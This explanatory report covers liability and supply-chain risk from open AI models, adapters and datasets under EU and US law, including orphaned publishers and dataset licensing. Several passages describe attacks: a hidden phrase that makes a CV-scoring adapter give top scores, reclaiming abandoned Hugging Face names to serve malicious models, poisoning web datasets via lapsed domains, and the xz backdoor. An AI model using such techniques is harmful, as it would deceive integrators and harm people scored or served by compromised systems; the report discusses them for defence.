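The argument that an adapter is not software helps the hiring firm much less than it helps the adapter's publisher. The firm's installed software is a product with digital elements, and the CRA defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness or flaw of the product. For example, a researcher might discover that the adapter gives a very high score to any CV containing a certain hidden phrase. Applicants could use the phrase to manipulate the firm's product, so the firm would have a vulnerability to deal with even if the flaw lay entirely in numbers that are not software. It could filter out the phrase, or retrain or remove the adapter. If applicants were already using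 the phrase, the firm would have to report this within 24 hours and warn the employers that use its software. The CRA does not require the adapter's publisher to give such a warning.

The CRA has little to offer if the adapter is unfair to applicants without anyone attacking it.

A few duties do depend on whether weights are software, because they apply to "components". These are due diligence under Article 13(5), reporting and sharing fixes under Article 13(6), and the software bill of materials, the list of components that a manufacturer keeps for its product. Authorities may collect these lists across a category of products to learn which open-source components the EU depends on. The lists could show that many manufacturers rely on one free model, but only if manufacturers include their models. A bank's register of contracts cannot show such reliance. The firm would be sensible to list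 the base model and the adapter and to treat both as components in every other respect, since it has to examine them for its risk assessment anyway.

Article 12 of the CRA removes some of the overlap with the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, provided that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act demands. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately. Its cybersecurity requirement mentions attacks through poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, so the firm can't rely on a narrow definition of software to leave the adapter and the CV dataset out of its security work.

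The main CRA duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring systems. Like those rules, they do not apply to products already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them. As Orrick describes the final guidance, later downloads of the same software version do not count as placing a new product on the market, so the firm could keep selling a version it first offered before that date. Replacing the orphaned adapter afterwards would be a substantial modification if it changed the software's purpose or affected its compliance with the security requirements. A safer adapter for the same job should do neither. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to bring disproportionate burdens. The firm therefore has less reason under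 the CRA than under the AI Act to keep an adapter it cannot explain.

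## Who pays when such a component causes harm

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act let authorities act against a company that neglects its components, but people hurt by the product have to claim compensation separately. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), requires a manufacturer to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

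### A claim for a burned hand

The hiring firm's software is unlikely to injure anyone physically, so suppose instead that a company sells a voice-controlled electric hob. The hob runs a small open model with an adapter that turns sentences into commands, and the adapter came from a pseudonymous account that no longer exists. The owner says "don't turn on the back ring", but the hob turns it on and a cloth catches fire. She burns her hand, and the fire ruins her worktop.

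Article 6 lets her claim for both, including medical bills and lost earnings, but not for the hob itself. National law decides whether she can also claim for pain. She claims against the hob's manufacturer, which is liable under Article 8(1) for any defective component it built into the product. Under Article 4 a component can be intangible, and the manufacturer is liable even though it paid nothing for this one.

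The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A hob that heats up when told not to is probably such a malfunction. A subtler fault, such as misunderstanding one regional accent, would be harder to prove. She could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence. If technical complexity still made proof excessively difficult, she would only have to show that a defect was likely. Machine learning is one example of such complexity (recital 48). The manufacturer may contest the presumption, but it has no training records for the adapter and can offer only its own tests.

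Few defences would help it. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so the company could not excuse itself by saying that the adapter's maker never explained the training. Some spoken tests would probably have revealed this fault. The defence would be stronger for a hidden trigger phrase that no known method could find, but Finland will continue to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith.

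Even if somebody had sabotaged the adapter before the company downloaded it, the company would owe her no less under Article 13. Article 15 also forbids the company from disclaiming liability in the hob's terms of sale. People can bring claims for ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to emerge, so the company should keep its test results for a long time.

### Nobody to recover from

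After paying, a manufacturer would normally try to recover the money from whoever made the faulty part. Article 14 lets it pursue other parties who are liable under the Directive for the same damage. The adapter's maker is not one of them, because Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 15, an injured person can hold the manufacturer liable for the free software it integrated, but not the person who wrote that software, who never placed a product on the market. Even without an open licence, a hobbyist who shares a file with no commercial purpose has not placed it on the market.

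The position of a large company that gives away weights is less clear. Supply can be commercial even when it is free. Under Recital 14, offering open-source software on a public repository counts as making it available on the market only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the Directive to apply fully when a company distributes open weights as part of a commercial offering. A company that releases a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service seems close to that situation, but a court could treat the free release separately.

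| Who published the component | Liable to the injured person? | Can the hob's manufacturer recover its money? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with no commercial activity | No | No |
| Small company that sells it | Yes | Yes, unless the manufacturer agreed by contract to waive this right |
| Large company that gives it away to attract customers | Unsettled | Only if the publisher is liable, and the licence's disclaimer may still prevent it |
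| Account that nobody can identify | Nobody can tell | Not in practice |

Article 12(2) recognises the waiver in the second row, to protect small software makers. The Directive leaves waivers for larger publishers to national law. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, suggests that AI companies could ask their customers for the same waiver in licensing agreements. Small businesses would then pay for defects in the products of much larger companies.

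The host is also unlikely to pay. Distributors are liable if they fail to name a responsible party in the EU within a month of a request, but a site that only stores open-source files for free download is probably not a distributor. The rule for online platforms applies to those where consumers buy from traders.

A company that turns somebody else's free chatbot into its own product may be liable for more than one that reworks a commercial product. The Directive treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but exempts it from liability if the defect lies in a part it did not change. A modification counts as substantial only if it is made after the product was placed on the market or put into service, and a chatbot released non-commercially may have been neither. On a literal reading, the exemption then does not apply, and the company is liable for defects anywhere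 in the chatbot.

### Late national laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its new law, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The German law keeps the exemption for non-commercial open-source software, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December Januschewsky had found no government bill before parliament.

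If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The court applies the old national law and interprets it in line with the Directive as far as it can. The hob's owner would lose little from the delay, since a hob has always counted as a product, but somebody harmed by a stand-alone app would have a weaker case.

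### Are weights a product or information?

Under Recital 13, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover the content of media files or e-books, or "the mere source code of software". The hob's manufacturer is liable for the hob, so it would gain nothing by arguing that the weights are information. The distinction between software and information matters to a company that sells a model on its own, and to anyone who wants to claim against a commercial publisher.

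Recital 13 covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution". That reason also applies to weights, although one can argue, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, that they are only data, and recital 16 excludes digital files as such. The hob's weights turned on the ring without anyone reading them, whereas an e-book harms a reader only if the reader believes it and acts on it. The exclusion of source code fits text that programmers have yet to turn into a working program, but downloaded weights are ready to run.

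Weights probably count as software under the Product Liability Directive, even though they probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as computer code, while the Directive doesn't define it. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) interprets the word to include any AI.

Datasets are much closer to information. The hob's owner never receives the recordings used to train the adapter, and errors in them reach her only through the weights, for which the manufacturer is already liable. The dataset's publisher is probably not liable, even if it charged for the data. Bad data can still weaken the manufacturer's defence. The law firm Freshfields argues that courts should consider the AI Act's rules on training data, where they apply, when deciding whether a product is defective. Data that a product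 needs while it runs is different. Recital 17 treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product.

A harder case is a product whose only output is text, such as an app that wrongly tells a user that a dish contains no nuts. In Krone (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Bertuzzi expects AI companies to use this judgment, but points out that a newspaper is a much simpler product and that the case did not concern a component. A court could also reason that the app failed at its only function.

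### What the rejected applicant can claim

Under recital 24 of the Directive, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The European Law Institute adds that the Directive does not compensate lost opportunities in life, or distress that falls short of a medically recognised condition. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses.

So if the hiring firm's adapter marks down an applicant because of her age, she has no claim under the Directive for not getting the job. She can use equality law, usually against the employer, and if she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Data protection law may give her a separate claim. If the employer's contract with the hiring firm allows it, the employer can recover its loss from the firm, which has no one to pass it on to. If the contract caps the firm's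 liability, the employer bears any loss above the cap.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims like hers by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and Council (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Reviving the proposal would help the applicant prove her case, but the hiring firm would still have no one to recover its losses from.

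### The United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law. Most states hold commercial sellers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, according to the European Law Institute. The hob is a physical product, so its manufacturer would usually be liable there too.

The hob's owner never agreed to the adapter's licence, so its "as is" disclaimer does not bind her, but she would still need grounds to sue the adapter's maker. Strict liability generally applies only to those in the business of supplying such products, which excludes most hobbyists. She could allege negligence, but would have to persuade a court that someone who shares a file owes a duty of care to the users of products they have never heard of.

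The disclaimer is more likely to bind the hob's manufacturer, which downloaded the adapter under the licence, but even that is uncertain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, because copyright requires a human author. If that is right, the manufacturer needed no licence to copy the weights and may never have accepted the licence's terms. Escaping the disclaimer would still gain the manufacturer little, because without a contract it has no warranty to enforce, and US negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss.

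Manufacturers can also be negligent in how they choose and check components. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable when a wheel made by another company collapsed because its wood was defective. Buick could have found the defect by reasonable inspection. A court could apply the same reasoning to an adapter whose fault would show up in a few simple spoken tests. Records may help either side. If the hob's manufacturer had rated its adapter as high risk in an entry like the hiring firm's, an injured person's lawyer would quote the entry, and the defence would rely on the test results filed with it.

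The US cases that the European Law Institute discusses all involve services that the defendants run themselves, such as Instagram, YouTube and ChatGPT, rather than downloaded models. Many of these cases ended in settlements. The closest case for hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a rejected applicant to pursue discrimination claims directly against Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Applicants in the US could therefore sue a firm like the one in the hiring example directly.

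Legislation so far barely addresses free components. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that somebody else was at fault. In some states a jury could then assign part of the blame to a publisher who has disappeared, and the injured person might never collect that share of the damages. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would create a product liability claim against developers of AI systems and against deployers who substantially modify one. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

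### Should the integrator carry the loss?

The economic argument is that the law should place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 20,000 of the hobs are in use and the faulty adapter burns one owner in 10,000 each year, at an average cost of €60,000 per burn. The yearly loss is €120,000. If tests costing €30,000 a year would prevent three quarters of the burns, they would cut this loss by €90,000. The manufacturer will run the tests if it has to pay for the burns, but otherwise it can save money by skipping them. The adapter's maker won't run them, because they don't know the hob exists.

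The manufacturer can also add safeguards around the adapter, such as a button that the owner must press before any ring heats up. It can insure itself and spread the remaining cost over every hob it sells. Liability also adds expected claims to the cost of using a free download. If those claims come to €6 per hob per year, a documented component that avoids the risk for €4 is cheaper.

The objection to making the manufacturer pay is that it cannot see inside the adapter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers with different rights holders, and argues that owning the deployed system should not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. If no test could find the fault, making the manufacturer pay would not lead it to test more carefully and would only make it the owner's insurer.

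For the adapter, this objection is not strong enough to excuse the manufacturer, because the manufacturer decided whether to use it, while the owner had no choice and knows even less about it. The objection is stronger when the fault is in a large company's base model, because that company has the training data and could correct the model once for everyone. It has less reason to do so if a standard licence lets it avoid all liability. A sensible rule would let the injured person claim from the integrator, and would stop large commercial publishers from using standard terms to block the integrator's own claim against them.

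Some scholars would share the loss more widely. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that it is hard to prove how much of a harm came from the data supplier, the base model's trainer, the fine-tuner or the deployer. It suggests pooled funds as a possible model, like the one that US vaccine makers finance through a tax on each dose. A fund could compensate people when a bankrupt integrator cannot. But companies would have less reason to test unless careless ones paid more into the fund, and collecting from pseudonymous publishers would be hard. Article 8(5) of the EU Directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover from anyone liable. A customer burned by the hob may therefore get nothing if its manufacturer goes bankrupt without insurance.

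## When the publisher disappears: orphaned models and adapters

The hob's manufacturer had nobody to recover its money from, partly because the account behind its adapter no longer existed. Long before anyone gets hurt, a publisher's disappearance can also break downloads, leave flaws unfixed, and allow a stranger to take over the publisher's name.

### Five ways to lose a publisher

A free component normally comes with no warranty or remedy. If its publisher disappears, users can therefore lose only whatever the publisher was doing voluntarily, and the files themselves if they kept no copy.

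| What happens | What the integrator notices | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher deletes its account | Downloads fail, unless somebody else has taken the name | Identity, information, repair, notice and the files |
| The publisher transfers the component | Often nothing, because the host redirects the old address | The publisher it chose; the new owner may or may not answer questions, fix faults and give notice |
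| The company fails | Perhaps nothing for months | Information, repair and notice; any paid warranty becomes a claim against an insolvent company |
| The publisher withdraws the files | Downloads fail | The files, and usually repair; the publisher may still answer questions |
| The publisher loses interest | Nothing, until other software changes and the component stops working | Repair and notice |

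Users can easily miss a transfer. Under Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, someone with the right permissions in two organisations can move a model from one to the other, and nothing on the page requires them to tell the model's users. Users can see that a model has been withdrawn, but they can't easily tell whether it was deleted or made private, because outsiders get the same "not found" error in both cases.

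Neglect is the hardest to recognise, because weights do not wear out and a model that nobody has touched for three years may simply be finished. But the software around it keeps changing. *Bolo* (2026) tried to run Hugging Face models with above-average download counts using code copied from the official documentation, and many failed. For image classifiers, the most common error was that the program could not load software it needed. A competent programmer can often fix this once someone notices it.

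### Runway withdraws Stable Diffusion 1.5

The New York company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that turns text into images, on Hugging Face, and many people built add-ons for it. Runway removed the model in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company's explanation that the removal was a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively ...".

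Runway may have had another reason to remove the model. Stanford researchers had found links to sexual images of children in LAION, the index of online pictures used to train the model, and had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Days before the removal, a researcher at Berkeley had asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway's statement mentioned only maintenance, so integrators could not tell whether they had lost an old model or should stop using a harmful one. A supplier's notice should make that clear.

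Programs that fetched the model by name stopped working. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user named aki0327 took the error for a licensing problem and asked for access. Another user replied that a different page had the same content and would probably work. That page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, belongs to a community account with one listed member. By November 2025, the page showed 2.36 million downloads for the main model.

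The copy kept many projects running, but it also undid whatever protection the withdrawal gave. Before switching to a copy, an integrator should find out why the original was withdrawn. The copy's name can hide the reason. The model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people after it changed its policy in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users put some of them on Hugging Face under names like "Test model". Researchers had a list of the deleted files' digital fingerprints, so they could identify copies even under new names.

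### A name that somebody else can take

On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the account name and publish different files at the old address. A system that fetched the model by name could then receive those files, which might include harmful code.

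Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found orphaned models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services on which customers run models. In each case they registered an abandoned name, published a test model under it and gained access to the environment in which the service ran the model. They then removed the harmful part of the test model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose publishers' names anyone could register.

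These customers had chosen a model from the catalogue of a large company they had a contract with, and might never have visited Hugging Face. Because of the contract, they could complain to the company, but it had not noticed that the publisher was gone.

Deleting an account usually breaks the old address, so users at least notice. A transfer is more dangerous if the old owner then deletes its account. The old address redirects to the new one until someone else registers the old name, and users may then get different files without any interruption.

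Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models and stops customers from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, though either may have made one since. In the forum thread *How to change your username*, a user who searched Hugging Face's public rules in July 2026 found a promise to redirect the old address of a single renamed model, but no such promise for an organisation that changes its name. The user could not establish whether Hugging Face reserves old names. Integrators should assume that a stranger can still take an abandoned name.

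GitHub has a partial safeguard. According to its *Renaming an organization*, when an organisation changes its name, others can take the old one, but GitHub permanently retires the combination of owner and project name if, for example, people copied the project more than 100 times in the week before the change. This protects popular projects, but an obscure adapter with three business users would fall below the threshold, even though its failure could seriously affect the people it scores.

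### Adapters depend on two publishers

An adapter works only with its own base model, so its user depends on two publishers. If the base model's publisher withdraws the model, anyone without a copy can't use the adapter. If the adapter's publisher disappears, nobody will retrain the adapter when a new version of the base model comes out.

Suppose each publisher has a one-in-ten chance of disappearing in any year, independently of the other. Over five years, the usual minimum support period under the Cyber Resilience Act, the chance of losing the publisher of a single component is

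1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

and the chance of losing at least one of two publishers is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The rate is invented, and a large company is much less likely to disappear than a pseudonymous account. But the adapter's user always bears both risks.

A base model can also change without disappearing, and an adapter made for the old version can work badly with the new one. *Audit Before You Merge* reports that a Llama 3.1 model with four sound adapters merged into it solved 61.5% of the problems in a school maths test. Adding a fifth adapter, made for the previous version, Llama 3, cut this to 38.1%. Yet the mismatched adapter seemed normal when used alone on ten short prompts. It left the model's most likely next word unchanged 80% of the time, the same as one of the sound adapters. If the hiring firm moved its adapter to a newer base model and tried a few CVs, it could easily conclude that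 the adapter still worked.

*LoRA-X* (2025) proposes a kind of adapter that users can move between versions of an image model without retraining. The maker has to design the adapter this way from the start, so the method does not help users of an ordinary adapter whose maker has disappeared.

### How common is abandonment?

The figures for software are better than those for models. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) found that developers abandoned 15% of the widely used packages in npm, the main JavaScript collection, over six years. Less popular projects fare worse. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) found that about a quarter of libraries in a large Java collection did not outlast the year they were created. It also cites an earlier study of 1,127 projects,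 more than half of which became inactive within four years. The studies define abandonment differently, so only the rough pattern is comparable.

Most projects that depend on an abandoned npm package never remove or replace it, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024). Those that do act sooner when the maintainer announces that the package is no longer maintained. Such an announcement takes a departing publisher a few minutes, but the person who deleted the account that published the hiring firm's adapter doesn't seem to have made one.

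For models, the nearest figure to an abandonment rate comes from *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), which sorted about 382,000 models into two groups by how often their publishers changed them and put 83.5% in the low-maintenance group. That figure doesn't measure abandonment, because the groups are relative to each other and many models need no changes. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the list of the 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next, far more than on npm. Publishers probably have little reason to look after a model once most users have moved on, which leaves the remaining users more exposed.

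Earlier versions are often missing too. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of 330 major versions lacked a preceding or following version in the owner's collection, though some of the missing versions may never have been public. An integrator that dislikes a new version cannot count on finding the old one.

### left-pad, xz and the limits of copying

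In March 2016 a developer removed more than 250 packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. Among them was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add spaces to the start of a text. Software builds failed around the world. Another developer published a working replacement under the same name within about ten minutes, but many projects required the exact old version, so npm restored it a couple of hours later. npm then restricted deletions.

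A far more serious case involved xz, a compression tool in most Linux systems. Its maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, wrote in 2022 that long-term mental health problems limited his work. Several accounts pressed him to share control, and a helpful contributor known as Jia Tan gradually took over much of it. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions containing a back door. An engineer found it after noticing that remote logins took half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

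Users of left-pad knew at once that something was wrong, whereas users of xz saw a tired maintainer get help and new versions come out. Most of the widely used Linux releases did not include the xz back door because they still used older versions. An integrator should therefore check a new maintainer as carefully as a new publisher.

When a maintainer leaves, other programmers can make a fork, a copy of the code that they develop and repair themselves. Anyone may also copy open weights, but they can't repair them by rewriting a faulty line. If the hiring firm's adapter deducts points for career breaks, somebody has to train it further or make a new one, then check that its other scores are still sound.

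The cost depends on the component. The hiring firm's base model took an estimated 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour:

7.2 × 10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.8 × 10^9 seconds, or 500,000 hours

Retraining the base model would cost about $1 million in computing alone, and the firm would also need 15 trillion tokens of text and people who know how to train on it. Training a new adapter takes at most 2.4 × 10^18 operations, which would take the same chip 100 minutes and cost less than $4. But the firm still lacks good data to train the adapter on.

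The firm can sometimes work around a fault without changing the weights. For example, it could remove employment dates from CVs before the adapter processes them, though that would also hide relevant experience.

### The control for unsupported components

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must apply to their systems and that others use voluntarily. Its control SA-22, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SA-22*, covers components that have lost their support. An organisation can either replace a component when the developer, vendor or manufacturer no longer supports it, or arrange other support, in-house or from an outside provider. The control applies even to systems in the lowest of NIST's three impact categories, and it was not among those that NIST revised in August 2025.

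SA-22 covers components that nobody sold, because it refers to developers as well as vendors. But the phrase "no longer available" suggests that support once existed, so an agency could argue that the control doesn't apply to a free adapter that never had any. That reading would exempt the components with the least support, so the sensible course is to treat such an adapter as unsupported from the day it is downloaded.

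NIST's discussion allows exceptions, such as an essential system for which no newer technology exists. It suggests reducing the risk by keeping the component off public networks. That would make the hiring firm's adapter harder for an intruder to exploit, but it wouldn't change applicants' scores.

Policies at two Texas universities show how organisations apply the control. TAMU-CC's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components* makes the owner of each information resource responsible for it. Tarleton State University's *SA-22* does the same and adds a third option, which is to justify continued use of the component and document the approval. The hiring firm's entry for its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor works similarly. Allowing justified continued use is realistic but weaker than NIST's text, because a signed approval doesn't fix the component.

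### Fixing the version and keeping a copy

A firm that wants to keep using an orphaned component should first make sure that it always runs the same files. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code (64 characters with the common SHA-256 method) that a program calculates from a file's entire contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. If the firm records the hash and has its system refuse any file that doesn't match, a stranger who takes over the publisher's name cannot substitute different weights. A hash does not show who made the file or whether it was safe to begin with. If the publisher left a digital signature, it can help show who made the file.

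The firm needs hashes of both the base model and the adapter, and it should record where and when it downloaded each one. NIST lists these details among the documentation a developer can supply under a purchase contract, but the firm can record them itself.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend fixing the exact version in the code that fetches a model and searching a firm's software, including default settings and example code, for forgotten references to models. Fixing the version prevents an unnoticed substitution, but the system stops if the original disappears. For important systems, they therefore recommend scanning the model and keeping a copy in storage that the firm controls. Storing files the size of the hiring firm's costs very little. The firm should also save the licence, the documentation and the download page, and check that the system starts from the copy with the internet disconnected.

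Keeping a copy of a model can protect a user's access better than a contract with its provider. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,575 language research papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, mostly over the internet. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one model used in 34% of the papers, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. These providers are easy to identify and publish retirement dates, but their customers cannot keep the weights. Only 14% of the papers' references to closed models gave the exact version, so readers often cannot tell which model they would need.

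The licence has to permit the copy. Apache 2.0 does, and its copyright permission is irrevocable, so it survives the deletion of the publisher's page. Meta's Llama licences require users to delete the model if they break the terms and Meta ends the agreement. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, which is hard to reconcile with staying on an old one. A licence that permits a private copy may also not permit sharing it through a public mirror.

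Even if the weights stay unchanged, the program that loads them will need security updates. After each update, the firm should repeat its tests to confirm that the scores have not changed.

### An owner and an end date

Somebody at the firm has to do what the publisher no longer does. A named owner, with a deputy, should check whether the publishers' pages still exist, whether an address has started to redirect, and whether anyone has reported a fault. If a component changes hands, the owner decides whether to trust the new publisher before the firm accepts any update. The owner also needs the authority to switch the component off, because otherwise an adapter could keep scoring applicants after the owner has reported a problem with it. The firm might pay an outside company to maintain the component, but it would still need someone to manage that company.

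Since nobody will announce an end of support for an orphaned adapter, the firm has to choose a date for replacing it. NIST recommends renewing technology on a schedule throughout a system's life, and mentions unsupported components and untrusted sources among the risks of letting technology become outdated. The hiring firm has chosen 31 March for its adapter, but it should also list events that would bring the date forward, such as a failed fairness test or a loading program that no longer gets security updates.

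The date works only if the firm prepares a replacement in time. If it has sold the software with a five-year support period, it can't remove the scoring feature in year two without replacing it. It needs a budget, suitable training data and time for testing, and should probably start collecting the data on the day it adopts the adapter. If the firm has no replacement by 31 March, the managing director will have to approve the risk again in writing, and the auditor can ask how many times that has happened.

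## Public datasets that nobody answers for

The hiring firm needs CVs to train a replacement for its orphaned adapter by 31 March, and the only large collection it holds comes from a public dataset. Datasets have problems that free software mostly lacks. Their publishers have usually gathered other people's work or personal details, whereas programmers usually publish code they wrote themselves. Some datasets are only lists of links to material that others can alter, while a saved copy of code never changes. A model trained on a dataset also keeps what it learned after the publisher withdraws the data.

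### Licences from people who may not own the data

Someone who collects 10,000 CVs may own rights in the collection, but normally owns none in the CVs themselves. Mahari, Chen and colleagues observed in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) that most developers seem to assume they alone own the datasets they compile.

That study was the first of two large audits by a group of researchers and lawyers. They took 44 popular collections, containing 1,858 text datasets, and searched the creators' pages and papers for each dataset's licence. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a research catalogue that has since closed, gave no licence for about 70% of the datasets, but the manual search reduced that share to 30%. Users can often find a licence that the download page omits, though it may not allow the use they want. Hugging Face's label was more permissive than the creators' licence in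 27% of cases, apparently because people had often assumed that the licence for a project's code also covered its data.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of the websites and AI models that the data came from. Measured by quantity, 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources. For speech, the figures were 26% and 78%. The gap probably overstates the legal risk. Many of the text restrictions come from OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its output to build competing models. Those terms are a contract, and Mahari and colleagues note that it is disputed whether they bind someone who only downloaded the dataset.

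More recent work suggests that the labels have not become much more reliable. *Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% of them included at least one item with no declared licence. One tenth of the datasets with no declared licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a declared licence had trained on such a dataset. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled pictures, declares no licence on Hugging Face and reaches 1,709 applications. But ImageNet's own terms, quoted in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), allow only non-commercial research and education.

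Licence information is more often complete for software than for datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found that nearly all permissively labelled datasets lacked licence texts, but they cite an earlier study in which only 7% to 15% of packages in three large software collections had incomplete licence information.

Relying on a wrong licence label can be expensive. Books3, a set of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence label although the rights holders had given no permission. *Don't Trust the Label* describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. A downloader can therefore infringe copyright just by obtaining a file, even if its later use would be lawful. EU law has no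 general fair use rule, and its exceptions for text and data mining cover only works that the user can lawfully access.

### Datasets whose contents change

LAION-5B, the image index behind Stable Diffusion, listed the web addresses of 5.8 billion images with a short description of each. Users had to download the images themselves. Two firms that download from the same list a year apart will get different training data, because sites close or replace their images.

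Outsiders can also change the data on purpose. Carlini and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), found that popular datasets of this kind included links to domains whose registration had lapsed. Anyone who registered those domains could decide what later downloaders received from them, and so control a modest fraction of the dataset. They looked for signs that anyone was already doing this and found none. Abandoned account names on Hugging Face have a similar weakness, but a list of links depends on a huge number of website owners, most of whom don't know their sites are on it.

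After that study, the German non-profit that publishes the index computed a hash of every picture (LAION, 2024). Downloaders can now use the hashes to reject any picture that has changed since early 2023. The hashes cannot reveal earlier changes or restore missing pictures.

A firm could save the pictures as well as the list, but it would then be making its own copies of other people's work. Courts in Hamburg have held that an exception for scientific research allowed LAION to copy a photographer's picture while compiling a dataset. A company training a commercial product would need a different exception, which copyright owners can opt out of.

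Fixing the version is sound advice for an adapter, but it also has a drawback when the data describes people. *MONET* (2026) is an image dataset whose named maintainer, Jasper Research, expects to remove pictures when the people in them ask. Older versions will remain available so that researchers can repeat experiments, but only the latest will receive the removals. A firm that stayed on an old version would keep training on pictures of people who had asked to be taken out. It should therefore check for removals each time it trains and apply them to its own copy.

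### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

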